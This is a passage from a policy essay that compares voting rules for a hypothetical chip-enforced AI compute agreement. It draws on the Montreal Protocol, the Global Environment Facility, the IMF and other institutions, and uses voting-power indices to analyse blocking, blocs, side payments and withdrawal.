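The industrial countries gave up less than it may seem, because they were about to stop using CFCs ten years before everyone else. If the voting rule had kept counting current consumption, developing countries would soon have accounted for nearly all of it and could have blocked any change. Counting use of the regulated good shifts voting power to whoever cuts last. A chip agreement that counted votes by compute would have the same flaw if it made some members shrink their data centres while others kept building.

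Separate majorities have also come to protect the industrial countries more than the developing ones. Developing members now outnumber the rest by nearly three to one, so they could reach two-thirds of the votes alone, and only the requirement for a majority in the other group stops them from passing decisions that way. The requirement for a majority of developing members gives them almost no extra protection, because when everyone votes and one group is more than twice as large as the other, any two-thirds majority must include more than half of the larger group.

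### Adjustment by consensus

The members adopted both the new limits and the new voting rule by consensus in London. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists several later changes to the limits, including in 1992, 1995 and 1997. As far as is known, the members have never resorted to a vote.

To reach consensus in 1990, the members accepted a later end date for CFCs than the 1997 date many industrial countries wanted. Several governments declared that they would end CFCs by 1997 whatever the treaty required. The European Commission said it had "reluctantly accepted" a schedule that gave the ozone layer too little protection. But the members also agreed to review the date in 1992, and that year they brought it forward to 1996.

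The adjustment procedure was quick for a treaty. Proposals for the London meeting were due by 1 December 1989, and the members adopted the adjustments on 29 June 1990. The new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment needed ratification and did not come into force until August 1992. The adjustments still took fifteen months from the deadline for proposals, and a three-month chip ruleset would expire five times in that period.

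### Sixty per cent of countries and sixty per cent of the money

During the ozone talks, the World Bank proposed a larger fund, of at least $1.2 billion, for the ozone layer, climate, biodiversity and water. This became the Global Environment Facility, which began as a pilot in 1991 with the Bank in charge. Donors were comfortable with the Bank's practice of tying votes to money, but developing countries wanted one vote per country, as at the UN.

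When governments restructured the Facility in 1994, they compromised by counting both. The Facility's Council has 32 members, most of whom represent groups of countries. It tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have supplied 60% of the contributions. A group with more than 40% of either the countries or the contributions can block a decision.

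No donor has supplied 40% of the money, so no country can veto decisions alone the way the United States can veto amendments to the IMF's treaty.

The Council has worked by consensus and has apparently never held a formal vote. So neither the Facility nor the Montreal Protocol shows whether a powerful country would comply after losing a double-majority vote.

The Facility's second count reflects money paid into a common fund, as in the IMF. The Montreal Protocol's consumption count is a closer precedent for a count of compute because it reflected each country's own use of CFCs. Members replaced that count after three and a half years.

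### The same rules on a chip

A device could apply either kind of double majority if each approver's key carried a compute weight or a group label.

The table below uses the earlier hypothetical agreement with 100 members, in which the United States has 72% of the compute, China has 10%, eighteen states have 1% each and eighty have none. The twenty states with compute are the compute holders.

| A change needs | Can the United States block alone? | Can the other 19 compute holders block together? | States without compute needed to block |
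|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of states and half of compute (Montreal, 1987) | Yes | No | 34 |
| 60% of states and 60% of compute (the Facility's percentages) | Yes | No | 41 |
| Two-thirds of states, and a majority of each group (Montreal, 1990) | No, it needs nine other holders | Yes, any ten can | 34 |
| Two-thirds of states and a quarter of compute | No, it needs China or any four small holders | No | 34 |

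Under the first two rules, a change would need the support of both the United States and dozens of other states, so neither the United States nor the states without chips could impose rules on the other. But the compute count would not protect any other compute holder. The United States and 66 states without chips could restrict a feature of Chinese chips even if China and all eighteen small holders objected. China would therefore have little more reason to join than if votes were weighted by compute alone.

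Separate majorities would spread the protection more widely. A change would need the votes of eleven of the twenty compute holders, so either China or the United States could block it with nine partners. But this would protect the holders only as a group. If enough other states agreed, eleven holders that bought their chips from American companies could still single out China, and a different eleven could tighten the limits on American developers. The United States would give up a guaranteed veto and have one of the twenty holders' votes instead.

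The fourth rule is a compromise on the share of compute that must support a change. If the threshold were above 18% and no higher than 28%, the United States and China could block a change together, but the United States could not block one alone. At 25%, a change that the United States opposed would need the support of China and at least fifteen of the eighteen small holders. This gives some assurance that states with real data centres accept a rule before it binds them. It probably gives the United States too little assurance, since China and American allies could combine to restrict it.

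Negotiators could also give each group half of all the votes and hold a single count. Forethought describes a similar arrangement in the World Bank's arm for insuring foreign investment, where developed and developing countries have equal total votes. In the hypothetical agreement, each compute holder would have 2.5% of the votes and each other state 0.625%. At a two-thirds threshold, the eighty states without chips could outvote thirteen holders if the other seven joined them, so requiring a separate majority in each group would be safer for the holders.

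The second majority could also be counted by population. The Council of the European Union passes many decisions with the votes of 55% of its member states, if those states have 65% of the EU's population. In a worldwide agreement, this rule would prevent a majority made up of very small states from passing a change on their own. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, which is almost exactly the share needed to block a change, so they might be able to block one with a single small partner. The United States has 4% and would gain almost nothing from a population count.

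A Multilateral Fund for chips would need a different purpose from the original. Developing countries had factories and fridges to convert, so negotiators could list the costs and pay them. Members still argue over what is fair. In July 2026, Cuba said that the smallest users' costs were out of proportion to their consumption, according to UNEP's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). A state without data centres would have little to convert, so a chip fund would mainly have to provide access to compute or models. If both groups had to approve the fund's budget, compute holders could not withdraw all the access on their own during an agreed period, but they could refuse to renew it.

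### Who belongs in which group

Requiring separate majorities means deciding which group each country belongs to. The Montreal Protocol puts a member in the developing group if it is a developing country and consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year. One country told the London meeting that its consumption left it awkwardly between the two categories. UNEP's *Report Of The Sixth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* shows that two years later, members were still discussing how to classify countries and what to do about those that exceeded the limit.

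China would be the hardest state to classify in a chip agreement. It ranks second in total compute, which would put it among the compute holders. But it has about 17% of the world's people and 10% of the compute, so a line drawn at the world average per person would put it among the states with little compute. It already belongs to the developing group in the Montreal Protocol. If China moved from the holders to the other group, the holders would be mostly the United States and its partners, and China would have one vote among 81 in a group where it has more friends.

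States would also get different benefits depending on their group. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries get money and ten extra years to comply, so they have good reason to keep that status. In a chip agreement, states without compute might get subsidised access, but each would have less say within its group than a compute holder has within the other. A poor state might prefer the access to a larger say, while a rich one might buy enough chips to join the holders.

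A low entry line would make the holders' group easy to pack. If the line were 0.1% of the world's compute, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, American companies could put that many chips in each of 21 friendly countries. This would use about 2% of the world's compute, and the new members would outnumber the original twenty holders. Counting chips by owner would prevent this, but a government could still sell or give the chips away. A higher line would make packing more expensive, but it would also exclude more of the small holders whose machines the rules restrict.

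Members could instead list each group's members by name in the agreement and require both groups to approve any change to the list. This would prevent a group from being suddenly packed with new members, but it would also let the existing compute holders keep out a country such as India after it had built large data centres. India's chips would then be subject to the rules while its vote stayed in the other group.

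### When both sides can stall

Either group can hold up an urgent change. Suppose tests reveal a new danger and most members want to lower the training limit within weeks. Under the 1987 rule, the United States could refuse because one of its companies was halfway through a large training run. Or 34 states without chips could agree that the danger was real and still withhold their signatures until they got better access to AI. The devices would then follow whatever default had been set for a failed vote.

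The Montreal Protocol lets members adopt stricter limits on their own, as several governments promised to do in London. A compute holder could likewise set stricter limits on its own chips. But unilateral restraint would be a weaker remedy for AI than for CFCs, because a country that stopped training frontier models early might fall behind a rival, while one that gave up CFCs early could buy substitutes.

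Under the 1987 treaty, deadlock could also lead to stricter limits. The treaty scheduled CFC consumption to be halved in the year beginning in July 1998, unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A chip ruleset could have a similar schedule, with the training limit falling from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ operations on a set date unless a double majority cancelled the cut. In the hypothetical agreement, the United States could veto any new limit but would need 66 other states to help cancel one already scheduled.

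Such a schedule would let 34 states keep a cut in force after it had turned out to be unnecessary. It would also require negotiators to choose the right numbers years in advance, which the ozone negotiators failed to do. Less than three years after they signed the treaty, UNEP's head told them that halving output would not save the ozone layer, and they replaced the schedule in London.

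## The same rule changes under each voting rule

Intelsat, the IMF and the Montreal Protocol had different members and voted on different matters, so it is hard to tell how much of each outcome came from the voting rule. A hypothetical chip agreement with five members makes the comparison easier, because the same members can vote on the same proposals under each rule.

| Member | Share of compute | Economic weight |
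|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 25% |
| D | 5% | 15% |
| E | 3% | 10% |

The compute shares of A and B follow Epoch AI's estimates for the United States and China. All the other figures, including the economic weights of A and B, are assumptions.

### Counting the votes that matter

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) gives the example of a committee whose three members have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes. Any two members form a simple majority, so the member with 2% has as much influence as each of the others.

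The Banzhaf index is a common way to measure this. A member's index is the number of combinations of members that could pass a change but would fail without that member, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. The American lawyer John Banzhaf introduced it in 1965, unaware that Lionel Penrose had published the main idea in 1946.

Five members can divide into supporters and opponents in 32 ways. If votes are weighted by compute and a change needs 75%, it passes only when A and at least one other member support it. A has 72% of the votes and the other four have 28% between them. Any one of the four is enough, since even E brings the total to exactly 75%.

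| Combinations that pass | Number | Members it would fail without |
|---|---|---|
| AB, AC, AD, AE | 4 | A and its one partner |
| ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE | 6 | A |
| ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE | 4 | A |
| ABCDE | 1 | A |

A's vote is critical in all 15 combinations, and each of the other four is critical in one, for a total of 19. A's index is therefore 15 ÷ 19, or 78.9%, and each of the others has an index of 1 ÷ 19, or 5.3%. E's 3% of the compute gives it as much voting power as B's 10%, because A can reach this threshold with either one's vote.

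The same count gives these results for the other rules, in per cent:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 75% needed | 78.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | A |
| Compute, 85% needed | 45.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 9.1 | A |
| Economic weight, 85% needed | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 | A, B and C |
| Equal votes, three or four of five needed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |
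| Equal votes, all five needed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Everyone |
| Three of five states and 75% of compute | 47.8 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | A |

Raising the threshold for compute votes from 75% to 85% cuts A's index by more than 30 points, although no member's share changes. A now needs another 13% of the votes. It can get them from B or C plus any one other member, but not from D and E alone, which together have only 8%.

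The threshold matters in the IMF too. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) calculated the index for all 191 members at every threshold from 50% to 87%. The United States has 16.49% of the votes. Its index is 23.26% when a decision needs half the votes, but 16.93%, close to its share of the votes, when it needs 58%. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* found a similar pattern in the votes of 1999. The United States had more power than its vote share on ordinary decisions and less under special majorities. Petróczy concludes that negotiators should pay as much attention to the threshold as to the weights.

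Small changes in the weights can also have large effects. In the five-member agreement, E has influence under the three weighted rules only because some totals exactly reach the threshold. If a tenth of a percentage point moved from E to D, E's index would fall to zero under all three, and D would gain a veto under economic weights. Luxembourg had no influence in the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. It had one vote, every other member had an even number, and the threshold was 12, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. If a chip agreement recounted compute every year, a member could likewise lose all its influence, perhaps without giving up any chips.

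### Comparing one rule with another

The index shows how a given rule divides influence, but not whether a member would be better off under a different rule. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, recommend Penrose's original measure for that purpose. It is the chance that a member's vote decides the outcome if all members vote yes or no by coin toss. With five members, the other four can vote in 16 ways, so the measure is a member's count of critical votes divided by 16.

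| Rule | Combinations that pass, out of 32 | Chance that A decides | Chance that E decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 75% needed | 15 | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| Compute, 85% needed | 10 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Economic weight, 85% needed | 3 | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| Equal votes, three needed | 16 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Equal votes, four needed | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| Equal votes, all five needed | 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Three of five states and 75% of compute | 11 | 68.8% | 18.8% |

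E's index is higher under economic weights than under compute at 75%, but its chance of deciding a vote is the same. Its share grows only because A's vote is critical in 3 combinations instead of 15, which reduces the total number of critical votes. A also has a higher index under economic weights than under equal votes, but it is half as likely to decide a vote as when any three states can pass a change.

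A might still prefer economic weights if it mainly fears new limits on its own data centres, because it would then care far more about stopping changes than getting them through. Penrose's measure treats these two powers as the same thing, but the sociologist James Coleman separated them in 1971. Under economic weights, A can stop any change, but if a change fails, there is only about a 10% chance that A could have saved it by switching its vote. With equal votes and three needed, there is a 37.5% chance that A could have stopped a change that passed, and the same chance that it could have saved one that failed.

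The Banzhaf index can fail to show that a member has a veto. At the IMF's 85% threshold, Petróczy gives the United States, Japan, China and Germany the same index, 2.90%, although only the United States can block a decision alone. Almost every combination of members that reaches 85% only just reaches it, so losing Japan's votes would usually defeat it, just as losing the American votes would. But members supporting a decision that Japan opposes could replace its votes with those of other members, which they could not do if the United States were opposed.

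### Two ballots

Suppose the current ruleset stops training runs at 10²⁷ operations. In the first ballot, the members vote on lowering the limit to 10²⁶, and only A opposes it. In the second, they vote on raising the limit to 10²⁸, and only A and C support it.

| Rule | Lower the limit (B, C, D and E in favour) | Raise the limit (A and C in favour) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 75% needed | 28%: fails | 82%: passes |
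| Compute, 85% needed | 28%: fails | 82%: fails |
| Economic weight, 85% needed | 70%: fails | 55%: fails |
| Equal votes, three or four needed | Four votes: passes | Two votes: fails |
| Equal votes, all five needed | Four votes: fails | Two votes: fails |
| Three of five states and 75% of compute | Four states, 28%: fails | Two states, 82%: fails |

The other members can tighten the limit against A's wishes only if each member has an equal vote and none has a veto. A and C can loosen it against the wishes of the other three only when votes are weighted by compute with a 75% threshold. Under the remaining rules neither proposal passes, and the devices follow the default for a failed vote.

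The result under economic weights depends on using the IMF's highest threshold. The IMF's other special majority is 70%. At that threshold, B, C, D and E would have exactly enough votes to lower the limit, but A and C would still be 15 points short of raising it. Both proposals would pass under a simple majority.

The combined rule gives the same two results as unanimity, but would not always do so. If A and any two other members agreed on a change, it would pass under the combined rule even if the other two objected, whereas under unanimity, either of them could block it.

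### Who gains when a vote fails

If a ruleset expires without a replacement, the devices might lock down, fall back to a restrictive baseline or run on an extension of the old rules, and the choice among these can matter as much as the vote.

| Default | Who gains if A blocks the lower limit | Who gains if B, D and E block the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Whoever can manage without chips for longest | Whoever can manage without chips for longest |
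| Baseline ruleset | Members that put restraint before frontier training | B, D and E, unless they need to train large models themselves |
| Extension | A | B, D and E |

Lockdown would idle far more machines in A than anywhere else, which might push A to compromise. But it would also harm D and E if they depended on services running in A's data centres. The baseline would put more consistent pressure on A. If A blocked a limit of 10²⁶, it would face a stricter rule, so it would have good reason to accept 10²⁶. B might also be unhappy with the baseline, because its companies would have to stop their own large training runs.

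The outcome also depends on who can sign the extension. Suppose an extension needs a majority, with votes weighted the same way as for a change. If votes are based on compute, A could block the new limit and then extend the old one by itself. If they are based on economic weight, A would have only 30% and would need help from the members it had just defeated, who could refuse until A accepted a lower limit. The other four would also have the advantage if changes needed all five states but an extension needed only three.

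Under the combined rule, an extension might need support from at least three states that together hold more than half of the compute. A would then need two of the other four states to extend the rules, and those four could not extend them without A.

The threat to refuse an extension is harder to use after the second ballot. If a change needs 85% of the compute, A and C, with 82%, cannot raise the limit. A could refuse to renew the current rules, and B, D and E could not renew them with their 18%. But if the devices then fell back to the baseline, A would be giving up the training runs it already had in the hope of getting larger ones.

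### Members that do not toss coins

Both measures treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover defend this as a way to isolate the influence that comes from the rule alone. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which gives people the same formal position without making them equally successful. A voting rule may last for decades while governments and their preferences change, so its designers have some reason to ignore current disagreements.

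In a chip agreement, though, some preferences may last as long as the rule. If A and C always want looser limits and the other three always want stricter ones, E's index of 5.3% under compute at 75% is meaningless, because A always has C and never needs E. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring actual power by also considering the other members' preferences and strategies. This would be more informative for a particular dispute, but negotiators would have to agree on what each government wanted, which governments have reasons to misrepresent.

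Real voting can differ greatly from coin-tossing, as it does at the IMF. Kurz counted about 4.5 × 10⁵¹ combinations of its then 188 members that could reach 85% of the votes, or about one in 87,000 of all possible combinations. If governments voted at random, the IMF would almost never pass anything that needed 85%. Yet its members did pass the 2010 reforms, which they had negotiated before the vote.

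Random voting also makes small members' votes cancel out. Petróczy describes a body in which one member has 20% of the votes, 200 small members share the rest equally, and a decision needs half. The large member's Banzhaf index is 97.74%, because the small members nearly always split close to evenly, so the large one decides. If the small members had common interests, they could outvote it four to one. A chip agreement with one large holder and many states with few chips would be fairly similar, so the index could greatly exaggerate the large holder's influence.

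In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-tossing assumption against American and European elections and rejected it. Large electorates produced fewer close results than the assumption predicts, because voters share opinions and influences. Governments do too, although data on citizens voting in elections cannot show how often five governments would split three to two.

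### Blocs

The indexes change when some members always vote together. Suppose B, C, D and E form a bloc when votes are weighted by compute and the threshold is 75%. Their separate indexes add up to about 21%, but as a bloc they have an index of 50%, the same as A, because nothing can pass unless both sides agree. A can no longer win the support of E alone.

Under economic weights, D and E gain a veto if they vote together, since their combined weight is 25%. When each member has one vote and three votes are needed, any three members that promise to vote together can pass whatever they like, leaving the other two with no influence despite their equal votes.

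A bloc's power can differ from the sum of its members' power. In Felsenthal and Machover's example from the Council of 1958, the separate chances of France, Germany and Belgium deciding a vote add up to 81.25%, but as a bloc they would have had a 75% chance. Whether a bloc helps its members depends on the voting rule and on who else is voting. Members also give up the freedom to disagree, which could matter a lot to a state that agrees with its partners about military AI but not about access to models.

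### Bargains and side payments

In the second ballot, raising the limit fails by one member's vote under three rules. If A and C persuade any one of B, D and E, the change passes with 85% of the compute, with three equal votes, or with three states and 75% of the compute. They could offer chips or access to a model to E in return for its signature. Because A and C need only one of the three members, they could also make B, D and E compete for the deal and give up very little.

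Economic weights make this much harder. A and C would need B, which has a veto, and either D or E. B could ask for a lot in return for its vote, because no other state could replace it. With equal votes and four needed, A and C would have to win over any two of B, D and E. States that want to lower the limit must persuade A under every rule that gives A a veto.

Penrose's measure can put a price on a vote, but only for a buyer who knows nothing about the other members. Felsenthal and Machover imagine a buyer who will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails. The buyer should pay at most £1 million times a member's chance of deciding the outcome to control that member's vote. E's vote would be worth up to £62,500 when votes are weighted by compute and 75% is needed, and up to £375,000 when members have equal votes and three are needed. In a real negotiation, governments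 would have some idea of who was undecided, so some votes might be worth far more and others nothing.

A different measure, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, treats a successful vote as a fixed prize for the winners to divide. For compute votes at 85%, it gives A 56.7%, compared with 45.5% on the Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover think this is the wrong model for most public decisions, because the outcome affects everyone, including those who voted against it. A limit on training runs is such a decision. The prize model fits better if the members are really bargaining over how to share subsidies or access to A's chips.

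A member's measured voting power can depend heavily on the index used. The index in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) gives 111 of 188 IMF members no power, while the Banzhaf index gives even Nauru 0.03% when a decision needs half the votes. A government unhappy with its share could probably find an index that supported its complaint.

### Leaving after a lost vote

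Under equal votes, A and E each have an index of 20%. But A would take 72% of the compute with it if it left the agreement, compared with 3% for E, though only A's new chips would be free of the rules. The other four might therefore soften a proposal they had enough votes to pass in order to keep A in the agreement, and no voting index measures this kind of influence.

The threat of exit is believable. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). He directed government departments to stop participating in these bodies and funding them.

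An easy exit can also make strong states more willing to join. Forethought reports that Western powers accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) partly because it was mainly a forum for negotiation and they could leave easily. A chip agreement would lack both features if its votes were binding and its devices kept enforcing the rules after a member left.

Strong states can also leave together and start a new agreement. When some GATT members resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the major trading powers withdrew and founded the World Trade Organization under a new treaty. Members that wanted to keep their trade benefits with those powers had to join, even if they disliked the new terms. In the five-member agreement, A and C might do the same after losing the second ballot. Their new agreement would start with 82% of the compute, and B, D and E would have to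 decide whether they could manage outside it.

### The rules in real institutions

The UN Security Council is a real case that combines equal votes with vetoes. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Forethought describes the result as gridlock by default. The great powers insisted on the veto, while smaller states wanted a majority large enough to require several of their votes.

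The table lists the rules for important decisions. "Binding" means binding under international law, since none of these bodies can enforce a decision through members' own machines.

| Body | Basis of votes | Who can block | Are decisions binding? | Did the strongest states join and stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Expected use of the satellites | The United States alone | Yes, on the shared system | The United States did; the Soviet Union was not a founder |
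| Intelsat from 1973 | Actual use, capped at 40% | The United States with three other governors | Yes, on the shared system; only advice on separate satellites | The United States stayed after losing its veto |
| IMF | Economic weight and basic votes | The United States alone, if 85% is needed | Yes, but a member's quota cannot change without its consent | The United States and China are members |
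| World Bank | Shares and basic votes | The United States alone, on amendments | Yes | The United States and China are members |
| UN General Assembly | One per state | More than a third of those voting | Mostly not, except on the UN's own affairs | Yes, though the United States is leaving many UN bodies |
| UN Security Council | One per member | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Yes, on peace and security | Yes, all five with a veto |
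| Seabed Authority's Council | One per member, with chambers | Three members of a four-seat chamber; any one member on mining rules | Yes, for members of the Authority | China and Russia joined; the United States never did |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 rule | One per state, and consumption | More than a third of those voting, or states with more than half of consumption | Yes, for chemicals already covered | The United States joined; China and India at first did not |
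| Montreal Protocol, 1990 rule | One per state, with two groups | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | Yes, for chemicals already covered | China and India joined as well |
| Global Environment Facility | One per country, and contributions | More than 40% of countries or of contributions | Yes, on the fund's spending | The United States and China joined |
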